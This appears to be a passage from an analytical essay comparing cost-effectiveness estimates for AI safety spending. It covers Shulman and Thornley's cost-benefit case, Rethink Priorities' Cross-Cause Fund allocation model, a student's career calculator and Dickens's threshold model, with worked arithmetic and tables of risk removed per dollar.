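Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley had already argued that governments don't need to care about distant generations to justify spending much more on catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley test a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and use Toby Ord's estimates to put an American's risk of dying in one at about 1% over the next decade. Then they calculate the benefit of the measures:

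1. The measures cost the United States at most $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the world's people. The measures therefore save 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
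4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley actually expect the spending to reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is 20 times the cost.

The first step is the weak point, because they don't derive the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Instead, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This may well be true, but it is the same kind of judgement as the 1% in donors' models.

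The calculation also shows little about AI in particular. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the about $320 billion in itemised costs. Most of the rest goes to biosecurity, and Shulman and Thornley think the government could justify that spending by the risk of another pandemic like Covid-19, without counting any other benefit. Spending on AI safety can't be justified in the same way because there is no similar record of past AI disasters.

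Shulman and Thornley recommend an ordinary cost-benefit test partly for political reasons. A government that gave full weight to all possible future people would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living voters for tiny reductions in risk, and they would vote it out. Shulman and Thornley think a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it would fund the best measures and further measures would add little. Governments could also count what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. An annual $5 per American would provide $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

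### Passing the test and beating malaria nets

Another commenter on the forum post about Jones's paper noted that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of $10 million. A project can therefore pass the government's test while saving far fewer lives than malaria nets would for the same money.

The factor of 2,000 overstates the gap, because the government's test counts only American lives and a measure that prevents extinction saves everyone. Removing one basis point of risk saves 800,000 people worldwide on average, including 34,000 Americans, whose lives are worth $340 billion at $10 million each. A project that only just passed the test would therefore cost $425,000 per life saved, about 100 times as much as malaria nets cost per life saved.

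For a donor who counts only people now alive, the earlier break-even point with global health was $3.2 billion per basis point. A project that costs between $3.2 billion and $340 billion per basis point is a good investment for the American government but a worse use of that donor's money than global health. Two of the four estimates in the earlier comparison, $5.2 billion and $10 billion, fall in this range.

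Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost $400 billion. If they cut catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 per life. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, still several times GiveWell's figure. The AI measures could be much more or less cost-effective than this average. If the $10 billion for AI produced a tenth of the 0.1-point reduction, it would save lives at $20,000 each. If it produced half of the 0.5-point reduction, the cost would be $800 per life.

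A government official usually can't move a safety budget to malaria nets in the Congo, so the alternative to an AI programme is more likely to be something like a road safety rule that saves lives at several million dollars each. Compared with that, even an expensive AI programme may be good value. For a donor, this comparison is most useful in judging political advocacy. If a small campaign has a real chance of moving billions of public dollars into effective safety work, the donor can compare the campaign's own cost with spending on malaria nets and treat the public money as coming from much less effective uses. The estimate also has to include the probability that the campaign changes the budget.

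## A fund that divides donations by a model

On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a model to divide them among eight other funds. Donors who can't decide between AI safety, malaria nets and other causes can give to it, and it charges no fee. Rethink Priorities also launched the Donor Compass, an online quiz that uses the same model to suggest a split based on the user's own views.

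| Cause | Funds |
|---|---|
| Global health | GiveWell's All Grants Fund, Lead Exposure Action Fund |
| Animal welfare | EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund's cage-free fund and its general farm animal fund |
| Global catastrophic risks | Sentinel Bio (biosecurity), Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, Longview's Frontier AI Fund |

At launch, the calculation had four steps:

1. Simulate each fund's effects and sort the results into a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles, which are different ways of averaging good and bad outcomes.
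2. Turn each grid into a single score under each of 14 worldviews. A worldview is a bundle of moral weights, time discounts, risk attitude and beliefs about AI.
3. Divide an assumed budget of $200 million among the funds in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives money. Do this with each of nine methods for settling disagreements between worldviews.
4. Average the nine answers, giving more weight to the methods that Rethink Priorities trusts more.

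The organisation has since revised the model. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now describes six methods instead of nine, along with several new inputs.

### From simulations to scores

The simulations measure global health in years of life saved, years of disability averted and doublings of someone's income for a year. They measure animal welfare in years of suffering averted for each kind of animal. They measure work on catastrophic risks in expected years of life saved. The six periods are 0–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–100, 100–500 and more than 500 years from now.

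Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines the risk profiles. The neutral profile uses the ordinary expected value. The upside-sceptical profile gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, 1% of normal weight to an outcome at the 99th, and no weight to anything above the 99.9th. Other profiles multiply harms by five or use the weighted linear utility that Duffy tested in 2023. The most cautious profile gives less weight to large benefits and more weight to harms.

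A worldview uses one column of the grid. For each kind of effect, the score is

moral weight × Σ (effect in the period × weight of the period)

and the fund's total score is the sum over all its effects.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* applies this to a risk-neutral worldview that counts only humans. The weights fall from 1 for the first five years to 0.1 for everything after 500 years. For each million dollars, GiveWell's fund saves about 11,700 life-years in the first five years and 1,300 later, or 12,900 after discounting. Less disability and higher incomes raise the total to 20,024. Sentinel Bio's score is 1.12 × 10<sup>31</sup>, almost entirely because of people who might live more than 500 years from now.

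The simulations capture only part of the model's uncertainty. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, most inputs are still single numbers, though the team hopes to add distributions later in 2026.

### Two funds and two worldviews

Suppose that a donor has $10 million and only two options, GiveWell's fund and Longview's Frontier AI Fund. The donor is torn between two worldviews that differ only in their risk profile, and gives 20% credence to the neutral one and 80% to the upside-sceptical one. These are the scores from the Rethink Priorities example, with Sentinel Bio added for comparison:

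| | Neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's All Grants Fund | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Frontier AI Fund | 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −2.71 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10<sup>31</sup> | −5.18 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

Credence weighting, one method of combining worldviews, divides the money among them in proportion to their credences. The neutral worldview's $2 million goes to the AI fund, and the sceptical worldview's $8 million goes to GiveWell's fund.

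Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages the scores before spending anything. The AI fund's average is

0.2 × 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup> − 0.8 × 2.71 × 10<sup>31</sup> ≈ −2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup>

so GiveWell's fund gets the whole $10 million. If the donor trusts both methods equally, the final split is $1 million for the AI fund and $9 million for GiveWell's.

Replacing the AI fund with Sentinel Bio doesn't change the split under credence weighting. But Sentinel Bio's average score is about 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup>, so averaging the scores gives it all the money, even though the donor has 80% credence in a worldview that rates it as harmful. With these numbers, averaging the scores funds Sentinel Bio whenever credence in the neutral worldview is above about 4%, but funds the AI fund only when that credence is above about 96%.

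Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with enormous stakes dominates a decision despite a low credence. To limit this, Rethink Priorities prioritizes bargaining methods such as Nash bargaining, which treat worldviews like delegates negotiating a split. It also advises against giving any single method more than 50% credence.

Diminishing returns spread the money further, but only among funds with similar scores. If the neutral worldview alone has $100 million to allocate in the same example, Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and the nuclear fund gets $40 million. Their scores differ by 1%, so a small drop in one makes the other the better choice. Sentinel Bio's score would have to fall by a factor of more than 10<sup>26</sup> before GiveWell's fund received anything.

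Donors who are unsure of their values can spread money across worldviews so that the whole budget doesn't go to the causes favoured by a view with astronomical numbers. This also ensures that some of the money does good if one of the worldviews is badly wrong, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between them. By the sceptical worldview's scores, the $2 million that credence weighting gives to the AI fund does vastly more harm than the other $8 million does good, while by the neutral worldview's scores, the $8 million is almost entirely wasted.

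The credences are judgements. A reader of the launch post noticed that the fund gives 60% credence to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and said his own was far lower. All the worldviews also use the same estimates of what each fund achieves. If Rethink Priorities has overestimated how much AI safety grants reduce risk, adding worldviews won't correct the error.

### The estimate for the AI fund

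The Frontier AI Fund pays for research, engineering, training, communications and advocacy. The fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*.

To estimate a fund's effect, Rethink Priorities models the fund's work and asks the fund for data. Where data are missing, Rethink Priorities uses existing research and experts' views. It bases the curve for diminishing returns on its own assessments and those of fund managers and outside experts. For the funds that work on catastrophic risks, it says it is uncertain how to divide extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and how much a given project reduces each risk.

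The Rethink Priorities walkthrough gives scores for the AI fund, but not the risk removed per dollar or the chances of no effect and of harm. Dividing the neutral score by the weight of 0.1 gives about 10<sup>31</sup> expected life-years per million dollars, which is the reduction in risk multiplied by the size of the future in life-years. Even if a million dollars eliminated all extinction risk, the future would have to contain more than 100,000 times as many life-years as the strong longtermism working paper's main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> lives, at 80 years each. The score therefore depends heavily on an assumption about the future that is unrelated to Longview's grants.

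The two scores also show that the AI fund's expected value is a small difference between much larger gains and losses. The upside-sceptical profile removes most of the value of the best 2.5% of simulations, which changes the fund's score from 1.1 × 10<sup>30</sup> to −27.1 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Allowing for a small rescaling in the profile's formula, the removed gains come to about 27.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> and everything else to −26.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The neutral score is the sum of these two amounts, and it would be zero if the losses in the simulations were about 4% larger.

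The same calculation for Sentinel Bio gives 11.7 × 10<sup>30</sup> for the removed gains and −0.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> for the rest. Under these inputs, the AI fund is therefore much riskier than Sentinel Bio, with over twice the gains in the best simulations and about fifty times the net loss in the others. The AI fund's neutral score is a tenth of Sentinel Bio's. These scores come from the dataset of 31 March 2026, and later versions may differ.

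A project's score can turn negative even if its most likely outcome is no effect, although the walkthrough attributes the negative scores to the most likely outcome being slightly harmful. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model, the AI megaproject had a 1.9% chance of doing good and a 0.8% chance of doing harm, with the harm 30% as large as the benefit. All the good outcomes are among the best 2.5%, so the upside-sceptical profile removes about 97% of their value and keeps all of the harm. The project's net effect falls from 1.65% of its full benefit to about −0.2%. Under this profile, a project with less than a 1 in 40 chance of success can hardly score above zero if it has an appreciable chance of backfiring. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results.

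### Effects after 500 years

A reader asked whether giving the last time period any nonzero weight greatly changes the allocation. Duffy, answering for Rethink Priorities, said that it can. In the risk-neutral example, a weight of about 2 × 10<sup>−28</sup> on effects after 500 years is enough for Sentinel Bio to overtake GiveWell's fund. A donor who lowers the weight from 0.1 to 0.001 or one in a million therefore gets the same ranking.

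Rethink Priorities handles this by including "clueless" worldviews, which give zero weight to effects more than 100 years away. Five of the 14 worldviews at launch were clueless, and together they had 30% credence. Risk aversion can also keep a worldview from favouring catastrophic-risk funds, as it did in Duffy's 2023 rankings.

Duffy listed several weaknesses in how the model treats the far future. It assumes a time of perils, although existential risk might stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly. It also uses one weight for the whole last period, but the millionth year probably deserves a larger discount than the 501st. She suggested a discount that grows with uncertainty, like the one David Bernard studied. At launch, a single set of weights had to represent people who care less about future generations and people who care about them but doubt that anyone can predict effects on them.

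The revised model partly fixes this last problem. Each worldview now has a wash-out factor, for effects that fade or a future smaller than the team assumed, and a cluelessness factor, for doubt about whether distant effects are good or bad. But each factor is still one number per period. When a fund's estimate for the last period is about 10<sup>32</sup> life-years, the far future dominates a risk-neutral score unless a factor is almost exactly zero.

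At launch, Duffy said the team would soon publish a detailed sensitivity analysis covering this question. Rethink Priorities still lists the analysis as in preparation.

### The discount for AI risk

AI could also make other charities' work less valuable, either by killing everyone or by changing the world so much that the work becomes pointless. At launch, the model therefore cut the scores of all funds outside AI safety by 40%.

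Marcus Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, said that the 40% was an approximation not based on a rigorous model. He had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and combined their answers with his own judgement. He hoped to use a formal survey or an expert panel instead.

According to Davis, raising the discount to 90% moves little more money to AI safety. It reduces the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The scores in the worked example help explain why. Under the neutral worldview, Sentinel Bio scores ten times as high as the AI fund, so a 90% discount only makes their scores equal. Under the upside-sceptical worldview, the AI fund has a negative score, and no discount on other funds can make it worth supporting. The discount also lowers the scores of health and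 animal funds by the same proportion, so it doesn't change how they rank against each other under a given worldview.

A uniform discount is hard to defend for biosecurity. Davis noted that some AI catastrophes could involve engineered diseases, in which case better protective equipment would also reduce the danger from AI. He could imagine separate discounts for biosecurity and nuclear weapons in later versions. The revised model allows this by giving each fund its own multiplier for the effects of AI. The multiplier can be above 1, for example if AI speeds up research the fund supports. The model accounts for extinction separately.

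### The split and the first payments

Rethink Priorities last revised the launch split on 18 May 2026, two days before the announcement. Readers of the launch post put the share for animal welfare at 46%, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Rethink Priorities says the share is large because many worldviews give animals substantial weight, some projects help a great many animals cheaply, and the effects of this work are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Animal charities don't get everything because some worldviews value future people highly, others give animals very little weight, and global health funds can use more money before their returns fall.

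Rethink Priorities warns on the fund's home page, *Cross-Cause Fund*, that it is less confident in the split among the AI, biosecurity and nuclear funds than in the other splits, because this one depends on how much existential risk comes from each source. Small changes in those shares of risk can shift much of the allocation. The published percentages are therefore weak evidence for a donor who mainly wants to know whether AI safety deserves more money than biosecurity.

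Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round of payments distributed more than $700,000 among the funds, following the then-current split. That is less than half of one $2 million step in a calculation for $200 million. The recommended split depends on the size of the budget. In the earlier example, the neutral worldview's money all goes to Sentinel Bio when the budget is $10 million, but 40% of it goes to the nuclear fund when the budget is $100 million. A split calculated for $200 million can therefore spread a small sum more widely than the model would recommend if nobody else were giving.

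Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of a "megadonor" budget, which has to account for the best opportunities running out. This makes sense if the fund grows to about $200 million or if other donors follow the same split. Otherwise, the first few million dollars should go where the model allocates money in its first few steps.

The team may also hold some money back, because the recommended amount for some funds is several times their current budget. If the full $200 million were distributed, even a 10% share for the Frontier AI Fund would be $20 million, as much as it raised in its first nine months.

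### Disputes over the inputs

Rethink Priorities found that beliefs about animals, risk and cluelessness affect the allocation at least as much as cost-effectiveness does. Vasco Grilo objected that the Donor Compass offers too few choices about animals. Users of the quiz can say that only humans matter, but the next option values a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a human's. Grilo thought it was also reasonable to weight animals by their number of neurons, which would give a shrimp about one millionth of a human's weight, a thousand times less than that option. Davis answered that the quiz was a simplification and that the advanced mode accepts any weights.

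That is a fair answer for someone with firm views, but most users will probably stay with the quiz. The gap could also affect the fund itself if its worldviews leave out very low weights, because small changes in the weights of invertebrates can shift the animal allocation substantially. The revised model does separate the probability that an animal matters from how much it matters if it does. A risk-averse donor would see a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain as a gamble, but not a chicken that certainly matters half as much as a human.

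Grilo also wanted the model to include effects on animals that a project doesn't target. Hens in different housing need different amounts of feed, and growing feed affects ants and termites in the soil. He estimated that cage-free campaigns affect these insects much more than they affect hens, but did not know whether the effect is good or bad. Duffy replied for Rethink Priorities that the team had no framework for estimating such effects consistently across causes.

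Grilo found this hard to reconcile with a model that includes effects more than 500 years away. Another commenter, Nick Laing, thought both were too uncertain to include. Duffy saw a difference, because researchers already have methods for modelling extinction risk and at least agree that human extinction would be bad. But that agreement doesn't establish that a particular fund makes extinction less likely. In the team's own scores for the AI fund, gains and losses almost cancel out, so it is also unclear whether the fund does more good than harm.

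Critics can at least check the arithmetic for animal charities. The Humane League campaigns for cage-free housing, and Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that its work helped 11 hens per dollar in 2025 (range 2 to 44). The charity's own figure for 2015 to 2024 was 2 hens per dollar. Duffy multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15 because campaigns make reforms happen sooner, then cut it by 70% because the next dollar probably achieves less than past spending did. In a discussion of the Rethink Priorities report on the first payments, she explained that averaging the two sources gave 10 hens per dollar.

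Grilo pointed out that the evaluator's figure is also an average of past spending, so it needs a discount too, though perhaps less than 70%. A full 70% discount would lower the combined estimate from 10 hens per dollar to about 5. Duffy agreed that the fund needs marginal figures, and said that past averages were the best she could find for the first version. She also thought that other inputs mattered more to the allocation. A factor-of-two error is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the AI fund, whose results nobody can count the way they can count hens helped.

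Laing objected mainly to the makeup of the team that made these choices. He asked Claude, an AI model, to classify the researchers' past work, and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animals while none had a special interest in global health. He thought a team with more varied views would be less likely to lean one way across the model's subjective decisions, of which there were perhaps hundreds.

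Davis replied that the researchers on Laing's list were not the main contributors, and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. He had heard the opposite complaints from people who work on catastrophic risks and on animals. He accepted that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased about such comparisons, and asked critics to name the specific inputs they thought were wrong.

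Organisations that have given grants to Rethink Priorities run six of the eight funds, and Davis used to help manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Rethink Priorities discloses the grants and says it estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness independently.

Publishing the inputs makes an obvious bias easier to find, for example in the weight given to chickens. It helps less with choices such as the method for combining worldviews, whose effect on the split is hard to predict. Davis considered this unpredictability a safeguard, since nobody can tilt the result with an input whose effect they can't foresee. But outsiders can't easily tell whether such a choice was reasonable, and they have no similar model to compare it with. By Rethink Priorities' count, only 2% of the resources that effective altruism spent on setting priorities in 2025 went to comparisons across causes. Laing thought this scarcity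 gave the team a greater responsibility to be balanced, and Davis wished that other groups would build competing models.

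## Career calculators and the range of risk reduction per dollar

Under a risk-neutral worldview, Rethink Priorities' score for an AI safety fund depends heavily on the assumed size of the future. Two other models published in 2026 focus on how much risk the work removes. In one, every doubling of safety research removes the same share of the risk. In the other, making AI safe has a fixed but unknown price, and total spending must reach that price to avert the danger.

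### A student's career calculator

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to know how much someone would have to give GiveWell to do as much good as a new AI safety researcher. The student chose cautious inputs and got $13.6 million for a career of 3.6 years, from graduation in May 2029 to the arrival of AGI around 2033.

The calculator's main rule matches a suggestion by a commenter on Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022), who proposed a fixed percentage cut in risk for each doubling of the field's total effort. The student set the cut at 5% and noted that nobody has measured it. (Denkenberger and colleagues had assumed 3%.) If *k* is the cut per doubling, *E* is the total effort and *e* is a small addition to it, the addition removes this share of the risk:

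*k* × *e* / (*E* × ln 2)

The published inputs then give the following result:

1. A junior researcher produces 0.30 times the average output for two years and 0.70 times afterwards, so 3.6 years of work equal about 1.7 average years. The 0.30 comes from a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output.
2. The whole field will have done about 15,000 researcher-years, so 1.7 more make up 0.016% of a doubling.
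3. At 5% per doubling and an initial risk of 0.75%, the work removes about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> of absolute risk.
4. The student guessed that only 30% of this is counterfactual, because someone else might have taken the job. That leaves 1.8 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 1 in 54 million.
5. With 90 billion people at stake, the career saves about 1,660 lives on average.
6. At $4,000 per life, those lives are worth $6.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities.

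This is about half the published $13.6 million, and the student's explanation doesn't account for the difference. The calculator may have used 10% per doubling, the top of the range the student had considered, which would give $13.2 million. Or it may have left out a 50% chance that humanity recovers from the catastrophe. The 90 billion already includes that chance. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% risk of extinction in each generation, there would be 165 billion future people, and the 90 billion counts half of them plus the 8 billion people now alive. Without the halving, the result would be $12.7 million, but neither explanation is confirmed.

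The result depends more on the number of people at stake than on the missing factor. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive divides the result by 11, to about $590,000 for the whole career.

Even the full $13.6 million doesn't show that a career in AI safety is better than donating to AI safety. If a researcher-year costs about $100,000, a donor could pay for 1.7 average years of research with $170,000. One commenter similarly argued that someone who plans to earn money and give it away could fund AI safety for far less than the calculator's GiveWell figure. The student had chosen GiveWell as the comparison to persuade people who doubt that AI is dangerous.

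### Which probability of catastrophe?

The student attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student didn't know where the 0.75% had come from, and thought it had probably gone in unchecked while Claude was helping to find sources. After the correction, the student endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions about AI imply.

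The result is proportional to the initial risk, so the correction multiplies the result by 33. The table shows the value of the career under several estimates of AI risk, with the six steps above otherwise unchanged.

| Source of the estimate | AI risk | Value in GiveWell donations |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 0.38% | $3.4 million |
| The student's mistaken figure | 0.75% | $6.6 million |
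| Subject experts in the same forecasting tournament | 3% | $26 million |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers, median | 5% | $44 million |
| The same survey, mean | 9% | $79 million |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | $220 million |

The superforecasters and subject experts debated the question before giving their final answers, but they still disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. Part of the range exists because the estimates answer different questions. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, whereas some other estimates include catastrophes that people survive.

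An individual expert's estimate can also change by a large factor. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. He gave the lower figure even assuming no further progress in alignment research. *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (Dickens, 2026) puts the risk at 25% or more.

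The Samotsvety member also corrected the forecast behind the AGI date. The student had cited one from January 2026 that doesn't exist. The group's forecast was from January 2023, and the member considered it outdated. In the calculator, a safety career ends when AGI arrives. If that happens a year after the student graduates, the student produces 0.3 average researcher-years instead of 1.7, which cuts the career's value to about a sixth. An earlier AGI could therefore offset part of the 33-fold increase.

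### What a malaria net is worth if AGI is near

The calculator also lowers the value of GiveWell's charities to allow for the arrival of AGI. It averages three scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Share of the donation's value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| AGI has not arrived | 71.3% | 100% |
| AGI goes well and soon ends poverty | 28.5% | 10% |
| An AI catastrophe kills the child about two years later | 0.2% | 3% |

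The average is 74%, which raises the effective cost of saving a life from $4,000 to $5,400. To match the published career value, a donor would then have to give $18.4 million ($5.1 million a year) instead of $13.6 million.

Nearly all of this discount comes from the scenario in which AGI goes well. The student reasoned that AI would have saved the child anyway, which makes sense for a donation made after AGI arrives. But a child who would have died of malaria in 2030 gains nothing from a cure in 2033, so nets bought before AGI should keep most of their value. If they keep all of it when AGI goes well, the discount almost disappears.

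A discount for catastrophe makes more sense, because a child who dies in one loses most of the years that the net would have added. A commenter on SoGive's *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?* (2023) described an extreme case in which everyone has only five years left. Saving a life would then add five years instead of about 40, so a charity would have to save lives for £625 each to match one that saves them for £5,000 in normal times. In the student's model, catastrophe is too unlikely for this discount to matter. Even at Samotsvety's 25% risk, the discount would lower the value of nets by only about 7%.

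### Dickens's threshold model

Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, models research differently. The model assumes that solving alignment, which here means getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any goal at all without disaster, costs a certain amount, and that people solve it if and only if the world's total spending exceeds that amount.

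Nobody knows the cost, so the model uses a range from $1 billion to $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that it is above $32 billion. Another input is the total that people will spend. From these, the model calculates a 12% chance that spending exceeds the cost. Dickens thought 20% might be closer to the truth but kept the calculated figure to avoid adjusting the inputs to fit intuition.

The model, written in Squiggle, compares this work with "alignment-to-animals", which means making an aligned AI care about animals. These are the other main inputs:

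- Alignment-to-animals is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve.
- Each dollar spent on it now brings in more people and money, which multiplies its effect by 1 to 10.
- There is a 70% chance that an aligned AI will be good for animals without any special effort.

The work on animals matters only if people solve alignment (12%) and the result would otherwise be bad for animals (30%). If the two ranges are lognormal, their means are about 12.1 and 4.0, so progress per dollar compared with ordinary alignment work is

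12.1 × 4.0 × 12% × 30% ≈ 1.7

which matches the published mean. The median is only about 1.1, and the published 90% interval runs from 0.22 to 5.1. When Dickens counted benefits to animals instead of progress, alignment-to-animals came out 2.7 times as cost-effective. Removing the multiplier for attracting new people and money reversed that result and made ordinary alignment work 1.5 times as good for animals. Dickens concluded that the choice was close.

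The dollar cost of solving alignment affects this comparison only through the 12%. It matters much more for estimating how much risk a donation removes, but Dickens didn't design the model for that.

### What $1 million buys

The sources do not compare these models on a common basis. The following figures are new calculations from the models' inputs, with nothing subtracted for projects that raise the risk.

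**The per-doubling rule.** NunoSempere puts the cost of a safety researcher at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. At $100,000, $1 million buys 10 researcher-years, which is 0.096% of a doubling when the total is 15,000. With the student's original risk, the reduction is

0.096% × 5% × 0.75% ≈ 3.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>

This leaves out the 30% counterfactual share, on the assumption that the money creates new jobs.

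**The threshold model.** Dickens's description doesn't give the total that people will spend, but the 12% implies it. A quarter of the probability covers the range from $1 billion to $32 billion, which is 1.5 orders of magnitude. If it is spread evenly on a log scale, each tenfold increase in spending adds 16.7 percentage points to the chance of success. A 12% chance then corresponds to 0.72 orders of magnitude above $1 billion, or about $5.2 billion. The chance that another $1 million makes the difference is

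0.167 / ln 10 × $1 million / $5.2 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>

If solving alignment removes all the risk from AI, and the overall risk is 25%, as in Dickens's other post, then the risk is 28% in the 88% of cases where alignment remains unsolved. The reduction is therefore 28% × 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> ≈ 3.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup>.

Dickens's own model gives every dollar proportional credit because calculating the chance that the next dollar would be decisive had made the mathematics awkward. Dividing the 12% equally among $5.2 billion would make the result about 1.7 times as high, but a donor who wants to know what an extra $1 million would change needs the lower figure.

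**The cross-cause model's large project.** Users of the 2023 model recorded settings and results that imply a reduction of either 0.6 or 0.027 percentage points for about $14 billion. Dividing by 14,000 gives 4.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> or 1.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per million. (NunoSempere converts the 0.6 points into $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which appears to be a mistake. It is 60 basis points, so a budget of $8 billion to $20 billion implies $133 million to $333 million for each.)

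**Jones's baseline.** Half of the 1% risk is removable, and spending a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, removes half of that part. The first million therefore removes

1% × 0.5 × ln 2 × $1 million / $31 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

Grilo (2022), in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, collected six views on how much risk reduction a donation should buy to be worth funding. They ranged from 0.05 to 10 basis points per billion dollars, with a median of 2.17, or 2.17 × 10<sup>−13</sup> per dollar.

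The last two columns repeat the calculations with an initial risk of 10% for every model that uses one.

| | Initial risk in the source | Risk removed by $1 million | Risk removed if the initial risk is 10% | Cost per basis point at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-doubling rule | 0.75% | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 210,000 | $21 million |
| Threshold model | 25% | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 640,000 | $64 million |
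| Cross-cause model, more favourable result | Not used | 1 in 2.3 million | Unchanged | $230 million |
| Median funding bar | Not stated | 1 in 4.6 million | Unchanged | $460 million |
| Cross-cause model, less favourable result | Not used | 1 in 52 million | Unchanged | $5.2 billion |
| Jones's baseline | 1% | 1 in 8.9 billion | 1 in 890 million | $89 billion |

The highest figure is about 35,000 times the lowest using each source's own initial risk, and 4,300 times the lowest using a common risk of 10%. Without Jones's baseline, the ratio is about 200 with the sources' own risks and 250 with the common risk, so agreeing on the initial risk doesn't bring the remaining estimates closer together. The cross-cause results stay the same under the common risk because they appear to be reductions in percentage points.

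The median funding bar is in the middle of the table, but it only weakly supports the estimates around it. A bar is the least a funder would accept, and a funder may expect actual projects to do better. The six people also seem to have answered different questions. Denkenberger commented that Open Philanthropy's figure was for the last dollar it would ever spend, while the others gave a bar for current projects. Linchuan Zhang, who had started the discussion, called his own numbers "very not robust" and worried that others would base large decisions on them. SoGive derived a range of $100 million to $5.17 billion per basis point from a longer list of answers.

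### How much depends on the shape of returns

The per-doubling rule and Jones's formula give estimates of risk reduction that differ by a factor of 4,300 for the first million dollars, but only by a factor of two for the first $31 trillion. The next table shows the share of the initial risk that extra spending removes in each model. The figures for the per-doubling rule are based on an assumed cost of $1.5 billion for the 15,000 researcher-years.

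| Extra spending | Per-doubling rule | Threshold model | Jones's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.005% | 0.0016% | 0.0000011% |
| $1 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% | 0.0011% |
| $100 billion | 27% | 44% | 0.11% |
| $31 trillion | 52% | 100% | 25% |

Jones's curve is almost a straight line until spending reaches trillions of dollars, whereas the per-doubling rule implies that early money is far more effective than later money.

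If a year's GDP removes 25% of the risk, as Jones assumes, but each of the 14.3 doublings between $1.5 billion and $31 trillion contributes equally, then each doubling removes 1.7% of the initial risk. The first million dollars then reduces risk about 1,500 times as much as in Jones's formula, so the shape of the curve accounts for a factor of about 1,500 in the 4,300-fold difference. The student's more optimistic 5% per doubling accounts for the remaining factor of about three.

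The two 2026 models are much more similar than they appear. In the threshold model, doubling current total spending adds about five percentage points to the chance of solving alignment, which is close to the student's 5% cut in risk. The first additional million dollars has three times the effect under the student's rule, mainly because it is added to a total of $1.5 billion instead of $5.2 billion.

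They differ more for large budgets. Dickens puts three-quarters of the probability above $32 billion, so each doubling beyond that point adds about 15 percentage points until spending reaches $1 trillion. The curve is smooth only because the cost is unknown. If researchers learned that solving alignment would cost exactly $500 billion, adding $1 million to $5.2 billion would achieve nothing unless later spending covered the rest.

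The cross-cause model estimates the effect of a project with a fixed $14 billion budget and does not model how returns change with spending, so comparing its result with the first million dollars under the per-doubling rule is misleading. At an initial risk of 10%, that first million reduces risk 11 times as much as an average million in the more favourable cross-cause result. When the per-doubling rule is also applied to $14 billion, it gives a reduction of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in the cross-cause model. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the size of the budget, although the per-doubling estimate is still about 60 times the less favourable cross-cause result of 0.027 points.

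### Evidence that could narrow the range

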